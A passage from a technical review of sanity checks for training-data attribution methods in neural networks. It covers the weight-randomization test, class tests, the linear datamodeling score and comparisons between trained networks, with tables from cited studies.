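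Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, measured the effect in the first layer of a ResNet. They used CKA, which computes the similarity between every pair of inputs within each of two networks, then measures how well the two sets of similarities agree. This is close to what the weight-randomization test does with a representation score, except that CKA doesn't use ranks. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, two ResNets with heavily randomized weights had a CKA of 0.99, while a pretrained ResNet and a fine-tuned version of it had 0.95. After they subtracted the part predictable from the similarity of the raw inputs, the random pair dropped to 0.43 and the trained pair to 0.72. They made the random networks by adding large amounts of noise to a pretrained one, so a trace of the original weights may have remained. But *Similarity of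 Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, also reports that two random networks can get a higher similarity score than two networks trained for the same task.

This explains why the all-layer scores did worse than the last-layer scores on MNIST. The all-layer vector consists mostly of activations from the early layers. The small convolutional network has six layers of 16 channels, and pooling shrinks the image after every second layer. Hanawa and colleagues don't state whether the convolutions themselves keep the image size. If they do, the first two layers supply 25,088 of the vector's about 33,000 numbers, and the last hidden layer supplies 16.

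For the two rankings to agree, training must also preserve the geometry of the inputs. The same small architecture had an all-layer distance correlation of 0.79 on MNIST and only 0.13 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST digits are already grouped by class in pixel space, so a network can classify them without rearranging them much, but it has to rearrange the CIFAR-10 photos. Segment fits this pattern, since raw inputs also do well on it and its correlations are high in all six representation columns.

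A failure on MNIST therefore depends on the dataset as well as the score. All-layer distance does use the weights, and its correlation on MobileNetV2 was 0.02.

### Where to draw the line

Hanawa and colleagues require a "small rank correlation" but don't define "small". They failed the all-layer distance and the last-layer dot product because each had a correlation above 0.7 on some dataset, and all their verdicts are consistent with this rule. No representation score that passed had a correlation above 0.62 (last-layer distance on Segment), and every one that failed reached at least 0.78 on some dataset (the lowest was all-layer cosine, on MNIST). Any cutoff between 0.62 and 0.78 therefore gives the same verdicts.

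With a correlation of 0.62, a network with random weights reproduces a good part of the trained network's ranking, yet Hanawa and colleagues write that the last-layer distance and cosine had low correlations for all datasets and models. Both would have failed with a cutoff of 0.5. If that cutoff applied to the average over the seven networks, all six representation scores would have passed, including the all-layer dot product at 0.44. The last-layer dot product failed only because of its erratic result on Vehicle, since its next-highest correlation is 0.61.

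Their results table also gives a much stricter standard, a 95% band of ±0.088 for correlations consistent with zero. The five gradient scores always fall inside this band. Every representation score, including the last-layer scores, fails this standard by falling outside the band on at least three of the seven networks.

The band looks wrong. It equals 1.96/√500, where 500 is the number of test inputs, but the spread of a rank correlation depends on the number of items ranked, which here are the training examples. The band for a single test input should therefore be about ±0.026 for MNIST and ±0.095 for Vehicle, which has only 423 training examples. The −0.07 of Grad-Cos on the MNIST network would then fall outside the band, but that is a poor reason to fail it, because with thousands of training examples even a trivial correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero.

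A better cutoff would come from comparison with other correlations. Adebayo and colleagues did this at the lower end by comparing real saliency maps with random noise, which gave values within 0.005 of zero on all their measures. At the upper end, the natural reference is the correlation between two networks trained from different random starts. If a trained and an untrained network agree at 0.62, training has hardly affected the ranking if two trained networks agree at 0.65, but has affected it a lot if they agree at 0.95. Hanawa and colleagues don't report this comparison, so we can't tell which is true of last-layer distance on Segment.

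## What does a pass or a failure on the weight-randomization test show?

A score passes the weight-randomization test if its ranking of the training examples changes when random weights replace the trained ones. Random scores drawn separately for the trained and untrained networks would also pass, because the correlation between the two rankings would be about zero.

The influence function, as Hanawa and colleagues computed it, passed the weight-randomization test in every setting, although its pass rate on the same-class test was at chance for the small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

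### Noise lowers the correlation

Noise can also hide the fact that a score ignores the model. Suppose a score is the raw-pixel similarity of two images plus a random number, drawn afresh for each network. The pixel part is the same for the trained and the untrained network, so the expected correlation between the two sets of scores is

σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₙ²),

where σₛ² is the variance of the pixel similarity across the training examples and σₙ² is the variance of the noise. Without noise the correlation is 1 and the score fails. If the noise has nine times the variance of the similarity, the correlation is 0.1 and the score passes. It still contains no information about the network, and the noise has made it a worse measure of similarity too.

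*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, published at the CVPR conference in 2023, proves something similar for saliency maps. Researchers often compare two maps A and B with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between image patches. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. Independent noise has zero expected covariance, which leaves only C₂ in the numerator. Among maps whose covariance isn't negative, this gives the lowest similarity, which counts as the best result on the test.

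This matters in practice because the pixel gradients of deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise. The paper compared randomization results with an occlusion test, which replaces the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred patches, one at a time, and measures how far the model's prediction drops. Guided backpropagation does badly on the randomization test, but on 1,000 ImageNet photos, blurring the regions it scored highest lowered the prediction more than blurring those chosen by the plain gradient or integrated gradients. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score back through the network layer by layer, also did better than the gradient methods. The paper acknowledges that the occlusion test is imperfect because blurred patches make the images partly implausible.

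The paper recommends using the randomization test only as a yes-or-no check, never to rank the methods that pass. The same applies to training-data attribution, where a correlation of 0.01 is no reason to prefer one score to another with 0.05. Hanawa and colleagues used the test as a yes-or-no check, so this problem doesn't affect their verdicts.

### Parts of the network that should not change

The other half of the paper is about methods that fail. Adebayo and colleagues randomized networks from the top down, so the lower layers stayed trained for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake in a photo, the output can't depend on it, whatever the upper weights are. A faithful map will then leave the lake blank before and after randomization, so the two maps must be somewhat similar.

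Strong activations also tend to stay important after randomization. Suppose two equally large groups of activations feed into a unit with random Gaussian weights centred on zero, and one group is at least ten times as strong as the other. By a theorem in the paper, the chance that the weak group outweighs the strong group in a positive sum is at most about 3%. Skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer unchanged, have a similar effect. When the researchers randomized one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones. The LRP maps hardly changed either, which was appropriate given that correlation.

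Only some of this applies to training examples. Hanawa and colleagues randomized all the weights at once, so no trained layer remained. The argument about strong activations still holds, and it fits the dot products on the Vehicle network, which hardly changed. MobileNetV2's all-layer correlations were at most 0.02, even though it has skip connections, which could in principle carry the geometry of the inputs through an untrained network.

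The whole objection would apply if someone tested attribution scores by randomizing a network layer by layer. A gradient score multiplies activations by error signals. If only the output layer is random, all the activations stay the same, so a correlation well above zero would be correct.

*Shortcomings* also cites two 2021 papers that found the verdict depends on the task. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld showed that some saliency methods seem to fail because of the choice of task, not because they ignore the weights. Narine Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that the same method can perform very differently when the model and the task change. Results for attribution scores also depend on the task, since all-layer distance had a high correlation on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. Hanawa and colleagues failed a score if its correlation was high on any one dataset. Under that rule, testing on more datasets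 can turn a pass into a failure but not a failure into a pass, so verdicts from studies with different numbers of datasets aren't comparable.

### Repairs

Anna Hedström and colleagues (2024) modified the test to average results over several noisy copies of the input, which stabilizes the explanations, according to a catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. This is a sensible way to handle noise because averaging shrinks the random part of the results and leaves the systematic part, so a method can no longer pass just because its results are erratic.

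One could do the same for training examples by averaging each example's score over slightly perturbed copies of the test input. Averaging over networks trained from different seeds would be a closer equivalent, because much of the randomness in these scores comes from the training run, and perturbing the input doesn't reduce it.

*Playing the network backward* describes the backward pass as a distribution over paths through the network, and compares the distributions for the trained and randomized networks instead of their maps. The distance between these distributions separates the two networks even where their maps look alike. A training-data score discards even more information than a map, because it reduces two gradients with thousands or millions of entries to one number, and the test then uses only the order of those numbers. Two networks can therefore process the data quite differently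 and produce the same ranking. So a failure shows that training didn't change the ranking, but the method may still depend on the weights.

### The label can decide the verdict

The test result can depend on whether both networks use the same label for the test input, as the near-zero correlations of the gradient scores suggest. The effect is strongest with few classes. The table shows the correlation that the label alone would produce, calculated by assuming that the classes are equally large and that a score ranks every same-label example first but is otherwise random.

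| Classes | Same label for both networks | Different labels | Average if the untrained network predicts at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.56 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.27 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0 |

Two-class logistic regression is the clearest case because it involves no approximation. Grad-Cos is then the cosine between the two inputs (each with a constant 1 appended for the bias), with the sign reversed for training examples whose label differs from the test input's predicted label. The weights therefore affect the ranking only through that predicted label. If the trained and random models predict the same class, the two rankings are identical and their correlation is 1. If they predict different classes, every score changes sign and the correlation is −1.

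With random predictions, about half the test inputs have a correlation of 1 and half have −1. The average is near zero, so Grad-Cos passes, even though its ranking depends on the weights only through one binary choice. Hanawa and colleagues report averages with a standard deviation, apparently over their ten repetitions. Neither number would show this split, but a histogram of the correlations for individual test inputs would.

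Holding the label fixed at the trained model's prediction solves this problem, but the label alone then gives a ten-class gradient score a correlation of about 0.27, even if training completely reshuffled the examples within each label. It seems better to fix the label and also compute the correlation separately among the training examples with that label. This removes the label's contribution and tests whether training changed, for example, which cats matter most for a picture of a cat. For two-class logistic regression, the within-label correlation is 1, so training does not change this ranking.

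### A correct score can fail

The test assumes that an accurate attribution score must change when the network is trained. Very wide networks are a counterexample. Take a network with one hidden layer of m units and the output

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩),

where φ is the activation function and the weights aⱼ and wⱼ start out random. The derivative of f with respect to aⱼ is φ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩)/√m. The output weights therefore contribute

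(1/m) Σⱼ φ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩) φ(⟨wⱼ, x′⟩)

to the dot product of the gradients of f at x and x′. This is an average over m random units, so for large m it comes out almost the same for every random start. The weights wⱼ contribute another average of the same kind.

Training hardly changes either average, because all m units contribute to the output and each weight only has to move by an amount of order 1/√m to change the predictions completely. In 2018, Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that, for deep networks too, the dot product of the gradients stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. They called this dot product the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′).

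Now suppose that such a network starts with an output of zero and trains on squared loss until it fits its data. Its prediction for a new input is

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with α = K⁻¹y,

where K on the right is the matrix of kernel values between training examples and y is the vector of their labels. To remove an example, delete its row and column from the matrix, delete its label and solve for α again. The true leave-one-out effect thus depends only on the kernel and the labels, and the untrained network has the same kernel. A score that computed this effect perfectly would rank the training examples identically for both networks, so its correlation would be 1 and it would fail as badly as raw pixels do.

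A score can fail this test without being flawed if the untrained weights, the architecture and the data already determine which examples matter, and training doesn't change that. This would also be one reason why computing attribution scores on untrained networks, as Zhang, Deng and colleagues did, might work.

Classifiers with a softmax output behave similarly. At infinite width, Grad-Dot over the whole network becomes ⟨r, r′⟩ · K(x, x′), so training changes only the residuals r and r′. With two classes and a fixed test label, Grad-Cos doesn't change, as in logistic regression.

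Real networks have finite width, and their kernels change as they learn features. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with 16 channels per layer are probably far from the infinite-width limit. But networks can be closer to or farther from this limit, and the change in the kernel is easy to measure. One can compare the gradient dot products among a few hundred examples before and after training. If the dot products barely change, a high correlation is correct and shouldn't count against the score.

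### Comparing two trained networks

The missing comparison between two networks trained from different random starts matters for interpreting low correlations as well as high ones. If scores from two trained networks agree no better than scores from a trained and an untrained network, a pass is not evidence that the score reflects learning.

K and Søgaard (2021) measured this agreement in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*. They trained a simple convolutional network on 1,000 MNIST images of zeros and ones, and again on about 800 handwritten As and Bs from the CoMNIST dataset. They used four random initializations, which gives six pairs of networks, and kept the data order fixed. For each pair and each of 200 test images, they computed the correlation between the two networks' scores and the overlap between their top 10% of training examples. Unrelated rankings would overlap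 by about 10%.

| Score | Spearman, MNIST | Spearman, CoMNIST | Top-10% overlap, MNIST | Top-10% overlap, CoMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.00 | 19% | 12% |
| Influence function | 0.01 | 0.00 | 26% | 27% |
| TracIn, from checkpoints | 0.83 | 0.94 | 56% | 63% |
| Representer points | 0.91 | 0.90 | 62% | 64% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.66 | 0.91 | 59% | 63% |
| Grad-Cos | 0.87 | 0.82 | 55% | 35% |

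Influence-function scores from two trained networks agree no better than the scores Hanawa and colleagues got from a trained and an untrained network. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks and data, but it removes most of the value of the influence function's pass. K and Søgaard inverted the Hessian exactly, so a poor approximation of the inverse can't explain the low agreement between trained networks, but they found that small changes in the damping changed the scores a lot.

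The influence function's top 10% overlaps between networks far more than we would expect from its correlation. Outliers with large gradients would explain this. They get extreme scores in every network, but the sign can flip, so an image at the top of one ranking can be at either the top or the bottom of the next. The correlation over the whole list would then be near zero even though some of the same images keep appearing at the top.

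The effect of leave-one-out retraining, which the influence function is supposed to estimate, also has a correlation close to zero. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that noise from initialization and batch order often hides the effect of one example. Even a perfect estimate of the leave-one-out effect in a single run would look like noise in both comparisons, so low agreement between trained networks doesn't prove that a score is bad.

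The high correlations also need correcting because these data have only two classes. Ranking all the same-label examples first would by itself give a correlation of 0.75. If Grad-Cos does this, its 0.87 on MNIST corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.47 within each label, and its 0.82 on CoMNIST to about 0.30. The overlap figures are consistent with this. Two rankings that agree only on the label would share about 20% of their top 10%, and the Grad-Cos rankings share 35% on CoMNIST.

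### Both comparisons together

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) made both comparisons in one experiment, but for scores on words rather than training examples. They used four pretrained language encoders, including BERT, on four text datasets, for 16 cases in total. For each input, they took the highest-scoring 25% of words or word pieces under each of two models and computed the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two random sets would have a similarity of about 14%.

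| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy inputs) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

The 50% for integrated gradients is hard to interpret without the 56% for two trained models. The small gap between them means that training accounts for very little of the ranking. KernelSHAP is the only method with a large gap. Its 29% on the randomization test would also be hard to judge alone, because it is about twice the level of chance.

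Zafar and colleagues compared only inputs for which both models made the same prediction, which avoids the label problem. But in their untrained model, they re-initialized only the layers on top of the encoder and kept the encoder's pretrained weights. Since most of the network didn't change, the high overlap of the gradient methods may be correct to some extent, for the reason given in *Shortcomings*.

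More recent work has found the same instability in training-data scores. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (*F-INE*, 2025) trained a small network on part of MNIST in two data orders that differed only in which of two same-class images came first. One image got a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK (a 2023 method that uses compressed gradients) all gave inconsistent results when the data order changed.

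Panda and colleagues also argue that randomness in training can leave no single correct ranking. In their example, deleting one training example always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while deleting another raises it by 1% but only in one run out of ten, so the average effect is the same. Someone who trains once would rather delete the first, but someone who trains many times and keeps the best model would prefer to delete the second. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a similar example from a toy regression problem, where deleting one training example barely shifts the average prediction but makes predictions vary much more between runs.

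Agreement between trained networks' attribution scores is a useful baseline for the randomization test but a poor goal in itself. A score based only on labels agrees perfectly whenever two networks make the same prediction. K and Søgaard found that the most stable methods (representer points, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos) were the worst at detecting training examples planted by an attacker.

They recommend averaging scores over several models, which made all the methods much more stable. If scores from single models correlate at T and differ between runs only by independent noise, then averages over k models correlate at kT/(1 + (k − 1)T). The Pearson correlations on MNIST were 0.043 for leave-one-out retraining and 0.023 for the influence function, so the averages would need about 22 and 42 models, respectively, to correlate at 0.5. But an average describes a typical training run, not the particular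 network someone wants to explain.

### How to report the test

Three correlations, all computed within the same test label, would answer most of these objections. T is the correlation between two trained networks, U between a trained and an untrained network, and R between two untrained networks. R measures how much the inputs, labels and architecture determine the ranking before any training.

Noise lowers all three, and a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904 corrects for this:

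U / √(T · R).

It estimates how strongly the stable parts of the trained and untrained rankings agree. Suppose two scores both have U = 0.15, which looks like an easy pass.

| Made-up score | T | R | U | Corrected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Noisy | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The stable score changes with training. The noisy score passes only because of its noise, and most of what is reproducible in its ranking was there before training. The formula assumes that the noise is independent between networks, and it is exact for Pearson correlations but only approximate for rank correlations. It also breaks down when T or R is close to zero, as T is for the influence function. The test is then inconclusive, at least until the scores have been averaged over enough models.

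| T | U | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Training reliably changes the ranking |
| High | High | The score ignores the weights, or training didn't change what the score measures |
| Low | Low | Noise, or a real effect that differs between runs |
| Low | High | Probably a shared starting point |

The last case can arise if the untrained network has the same weights that training started from, because the two networks will give similar results if the weights hardly changed. Using a fresh initialization avoids this. In the second case, measuring how much the gradient kernel changed during training can distinguish between the two explanations.

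Reporting the overlap of the top ten examples and the spread over individual test inputs takes almost no extra work, and the spread would expose cases like two-class logistic regression. Random scores, raw-input similarity and the label-only score are useful references. The report should also state the damping for any score that uses the Hessian. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a ten-item checklist of this kind for methods that score input features, because a result means little without the assumptions behind it. Training-data attribution could use a similar checklist.

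The extra training would have been feasible for the networks of 2021. Hanawa and colleagues already trained each model ten times, but on a different random subset of the data each time. Two of their MNIST subsets share only about a tenth of their images, so the existing runs can't serve as the control. Training each network a second time on the same subset would have doubled the number of training runs and provided T for every score in their tables.

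## Do the tests agree with later benchmarks and with retraining?

The class tests and the weight-randomization test would be most useful if they predicted the results of more demanding checks. The class tests agree poorly with practical tasks, such as using scores to find training examples that someone has tampered with. There is less evidence from comparing scores with the results of retraining on part of the data, but it gives little reason to expect better agreement.

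### Mislabelled images and a planted artefact

Yolcu and colleagues ran the two class tests and two practical tasks on DualView and several older scores. They computed the influence function for the last layer only, to save compute. Their gradient score is the cosine between gradients of class scores and, unlike Grad-Cos, doesn't contain the residual.

In the first task, they randomly changed the labels of some training images and trained a model on the modified data. They then ranked the training images by the sum of their absolute scores over all test inputs and measured how early the mislabelled images appeared. A perfect ranking gets 1, a random one gets 0.5, and one with all the mislabelled images at the bottom gets 0.

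The second task uses a planted artefact. Yolcu and colleagues made the same alteration to some training images of one class, so that the model would learn to associate it with that class. They then altered test images of the other classes and kept those that the model assigned to the first class. A score passes if its top-ranked example is one of the altered training images, which make up 3% of the training set.

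| Dataset | Score | Same class | Same subclass | Mislabelled images | Planted artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DualView | 0.979 | 0.663 | 0.709 | 0.758 |
| MNIST | Representer points | 0.763 | 0.300 | 0.499 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | Influence function | 0.107 | 0.096 | 0.991 | 0.000 |
| MNIST | Gradient cosine | 0.979 | 0.975 | 0.030 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10 | DualView | 0.868 | 0.486 | 0.826 | 0.430 |
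| CIFAR-10 | Representer points | 0.614 | 0.358 | 0.532 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-10 | Influence function | 0.835 | 0.480 | 0.907 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient cosine (compressed) | 0.868 | 0.841 | 0.276 | 0.500 |
| Both | Random scores | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.030 |

On MNIST, the gradient cosine is best on the subclass test and worst at finding mislabelled images, while the influence function is the reverse. The rank correlation between the four scores' results on these two tests is −0.8 on MNIST and −0.4 on CIFAR-10. Between the subclass test and the artefact task, it is 0.4 and −0.2 respectively. With only four scores, these correlations are weak evidence, since one random ordering in six would give −0.8 or lower, but they don't support using the subclass test to predict the other results. The rank correlation between the two practical tasks is also −0.8 on both datasets, so no single test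 could have predicted both.

The influence function gives large positive or negative scores to examples with large gradients, which is why it both finds mislabelled images and fails the class test on MNIST. The mislabelling task adds up the scores over the whole test set, so a method can do well even if its scores don't depend on the individual test input. Ranking the training images by their loss would probably also do well, and would be a useful control for this task, as the label-only score is for the class test.

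The gradient cosine's 0.030 on MNIST is so far below chance that its ranking must contain information. In the last layer, the gradient of the score for class c is the feature vector h in the row for class c and zero elsewhere. The cosine is therefore cos(h, h′) if the training label is c and zero otherwise. A dog labelled "cat" scores zero with every test image that the model calls a dog, and low with those it calls cats because it doesn't look like a cat. Its total is therefore small, which puts it near the bottom of the list. Reversing a ranking turns a result of s into 1 − s on this measure, so the reversed list would give 0.97 on MNIST and 0.72 on CIFAR-10. The score separates the mislabelled images quite well, but the task only rewards ranking them first.

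In the same-class column, DualView, the gradient cosine and a compressed version of the gradient cosine have exactly the same pass rate on MNIST (97.9%). DualView and the compressed version also tie on CIFAR-10 (86.8%). By its formula, DualView should pass on nearly every input if the features are non-negative. Perhaps the evaluation compared the top example's class with the test image's true class instead of its predicted class. A score that always returned an example of the predicted class would then pass exactly as often as the classifier was right, and both rates are plausible accuracies for these networks. In that case, the column shows only that these scores always pick an example of the predicted class, as the label-only score also does.

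### Why the influence function misses the artefact

The artefact task nearly has a known right answer, because the altered training images cause the model's mistake. The influence function never returned one of them, although random picks would have done so 3% of the time. This can't be chance on MNIST, but it could be on CIFAR-10, where the artefact usually failed to mislead the model and only 72 test images qualified.

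The model probably fits the altered images very well because the artefact makes them easy to classify, so their residuals, and therefore their influence scores, are close to zero. These scores may even be correct, since an influence function estimates the effect of deleting a single image. If the artefact appears in 3% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or about 1,800, deleting one of them changes almost nothing because the model can learn the same thing from the others, though deleting all of them would remove the mistake.

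Gradient cosine and representer points find the altered images because those images resemble the altered test image in the model's features. In this experiment, similarity identifies the cause of the mistake, but the effect of removing one example does not.

DualView was the only one of the methods to beat chance on all four measures on both datasets. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (Yolcu et al., 2025) presents its successor, with a larger evaluation of eight methods on seven measures and three datasets. Yolcu and colleagues report that the successor beats the other methods on many of the measures, though not all, and runs up to a million times faster.

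In one of their examples, a network classified a photo as a wolf, although a saliency map marked the eyes and snout as evidence against that class. The highest-scored training images were all wolves, so the explanation would pass the class test. But the images that explained the odd saliency map were those with the most negative scores, all of them foxes with similar faces. The class test checks only the top of the ranking, so it would give the same result if the bottom were random.

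### Task or heuristic?

In the paper that introduced the *quanda* software, Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) classify weight randomization as a heuristic and the class and subclass tests as practical tasks, as the software's documentation does. They justify calling the class and subclass tests practical tasks by arguing that training examples of the same class are more likely to help the model make a correct decision.

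The class test fits better among the heuristics than among the practical tasks, as Hanawa and colleagues' phrase "minimal requirements" implies. People need to find mislabelled data, but they don't need an attribution score to find out which class the model predicted.

Bareeva and colleagues also treat a lower correlation on the weight-randomization test as a better result. This scoring favors noisy attributions, as *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* warned for saliency maps.

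Top-k cardinality, another of their heuristics, has the same problem. It counts the distinct training examples in the top-k lists of all test inputs and divides by the largest possible number, so it directly measures whether a score keeps returning the same outliers. In Barshan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the influence function gets about 0.10 and relative influence about 0.53. Random picks from the 50,000 training images would get about 0.63, so a score with no information about attribution would beat both.

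For a demonstration, Bareeva and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on altered versions of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photos. For the subclass test, they merged all the cat breeds into one class and all the dog breeds into another, which makes the test harder than merging classes at random. They also added a yellow box to 20% of the pomegranate images and labelled 200 sketches of pandas as basketballs. They gave 30% of the images wrong labels in a second copy of the data.

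They compared representer points, influence functions, TracIn and TRAK with random scores, but the set-up they describe doesn't include the same-class test, weight randomization or retraining. They also warn that they handicapped some methods. They used one trained model for TRAK, which is designed to average over several, and computed the influence function and TracIn for the last layer only. A low result in such a benchmark may therefore reflect these shortcuts rather than the method.

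### The linear datamodeling score

Retraining without a single example gives a noisy answer, so researchers often retrain on random subsets instead. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Sung Min Park and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures how well the attribution scores for a test input predict the results of this retraining.

1. Draw m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training data.
2. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The sum is the predicted output.
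3. Train a new model on each subset and record its actual output on z.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the m predicted outputs and the m actual ones.

The LDS of a method is the average of this correlation over the test inputs. It is 1 if the scores always rank the subsets correctly and about 0 if the scores contain no useful information. The sum in step 2 assumes that the effects of individual examples add up.

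A made-up example shows how the LDS and the class test can disagree. The test image is a cat, and there are four training images. The effect column shows how much each training image raises the model's output for "cat", and the effects are exactly additive.

| Training image | True effect | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Cat 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Dog | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ship | −0.4 | 0.1 |

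Retraining on every possible pair of images gives six subsets.

| Subset | Output after retraining | Rank | Sum of similarity scores | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 2, dog | 0.7 | 1 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Cat 1, dog | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Cat 1, cat 2 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Dog, ship | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Cat 2, ship | −0.2 | 5 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Cat 1, ship | −0.3 | 6 | 1.0 | 4 |

The similarity score passes the class test and has an LDS of 0.54. A score equal to the true effect would have an LDS of 1 but fail the class test, because its top example would be the dog. This dog resembles the badly fitted dog that corrected the model's tendency to predict "ship".

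The label-only score is a more extreme case, since it always passes the class test. Its sum for a subset is the number of training images in the predicted class. In a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that number is about 2,500, with a standard deviation of 34, or 1.3% of the mean. Such small differences would hardly affect the model, so the label-only score would probably have an LDS close to zero.

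A low LDS can also be misleading, since Vary and colleagues showed that randomness in training lowers it even for a perfect method. Another problem is that random subsets never remove a whole group. Half of the MNIST training set would contain about 900 of the 1,800 images with the planted artefact, give or take 21, so the model would learn the artefact every time. Finding those images would therefore do little to raise a method's LDS. The quanda documentation notes that the LDS only partly solves the compute problem, because it still requires training a model on each subset.

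### Comparisons with retraining

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) computed the LDS for Grad-Dot and for MAGIC, which differentiates the final loss back through every training update. They trained language models with 86 and 152 million weights from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic, and scored blocks of 512 tokens. The target was the model's loss on 200 held-out arithmetic problems that required an addition followed by a multiplication, an order that never appeared in training.

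They removed sets of blocks from a stretch of training, retrained from the same checkpoint, and compared the changes in loss with the predictions. For four stretches of 100 steps in the larger model, MAGIC's median LDS was at least 0.86, and at least 0.99 in three of them. For the full run of the smaller model, it was 0.22 and 0.17 with two random seeds, each based on 12 subsets. The rank correlation between unrelated rankings of 12 items has a standard deviation of 0.30, so neither result is distinguishable from zero.

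Grad-Dot, computed at a single checkpoint, had an LDS close to zero on the same retraining subsets. The same kind of score passed Hanawa and colleagues' weight-randomization test everywhere and their class test on 70% of inputs. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues found TracIn accurate on MNIST, but they checked the change in loss from each single update, while Lee and colleagues measured what was left of a block's effect after many more updates. Both results can hold because Grad-Dot can accurately predict the effect of one update and still be useless for predicting what remains after a hundred. Lee and colleagues didn't test Grad-Cos, the best score in the class tests.

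The rankings with high LDS values predicted the effects of removal almost perfectly, but only within a single training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the new ranking of the same blocks had a correlation of between −0.01 and 0.09 with the old one.

The type of data did carry over between runs. The arithmetic came in four formats. Two of them, worked examples in the same format as the test problems and bare facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the whole corpus, and about equally over-represented among the most harmful 5%. Blocks similar to the test input therefore tended to have large removal effects, but similarity didn't determine whether they helped or harmed. A score does well on the class test if it ranks similar examples at the top, whereas an accurate estimate of removal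 effects would rank some of them at the bottom. Some of Koh and Liang's sevens likewise harmed the prediction for another seven.

When Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples from a later part of training, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same number of blocks at random. Yet the average score of the worked examples was close to zero, because the helpful and harmful ones cancelled out. The effect of removing one block is also a different quantity from the effect of removing a whole group, and a similarity score may be a better guide to the group effect.

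Li and colleagues compared both kinds of measure on an image generator, computing scores from one part of the network at a time. They first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on artworks and measured the LDS for 128 groups of weights. Two of the blocks near the output did best, with an average LDS of 5.58%, while early blocks contributed very little. They then ran a class test with three sets of classes (subject, style and background). For this, they fine-tuned the model on 600 images with known classes and counted how many of the ten top-scored training images matched a generated image in each respect.

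The best weights for matching style tended to be in earlier layers, and those for matching the background were in particular attention components. A class test on one attribute, such as the subject, may therefore not predict the result for another. The part of the network that best predicts retraining also seems not to be the best at finding images of the same style, but this is only suggestive because the two experiments used different training data.

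### Which test is fair to which score?

Similarity and the effect of removing training data are different quantities, so a score can measure one well and the other badly without being defective. A score should be tested on what its developers say it measures.

| What the score is meant to measure | Scores | Fair test | Unfair test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing examples | Influence function, TRAK, MAGIC | LDS or another retraining check | Same class, same subclass |
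| Effect of training steps on the loss | Grad-Dot, TracIn | Predicted against actual change in loss | Same class, same subclass |
| Share of the output of a substitute classifier | Representer points, DualView | Agreement between the substitute and the model, planted artefact | LDS |
| Similarity according to the model | Activation cosine, Grad-Cos | Same subclass, on data where raw inputs fail | LDS, mislabelled images |

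Bareeva and colleagues make the first of these matches themselves, calling the LDS a ground-truth measure for influence functions and TRAK because those methods explicitly aim to estimate the effects of removing training data. The documentation advises expecting only similarity-based scores to pass the subclass test, which fits the last row.

The table omits the weight-randomization test because that test applies to all four rows, as long as training changed the network's kernel. It is also the least useful test for choosing between the rows, since all five gradient scores passed it in Hanawa and colleagues' experiments.

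A retraining test can be informative even if it is unfair to similarity scores. If someone wants to use a similarity score to show users the training images that caused a prediction, the score needs a retraining check, whatever its developers intended. Bacha and George, who used Grad-Cos to find influential training images, are in roughly this position.

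## Can the tests be used on language models and image generators?

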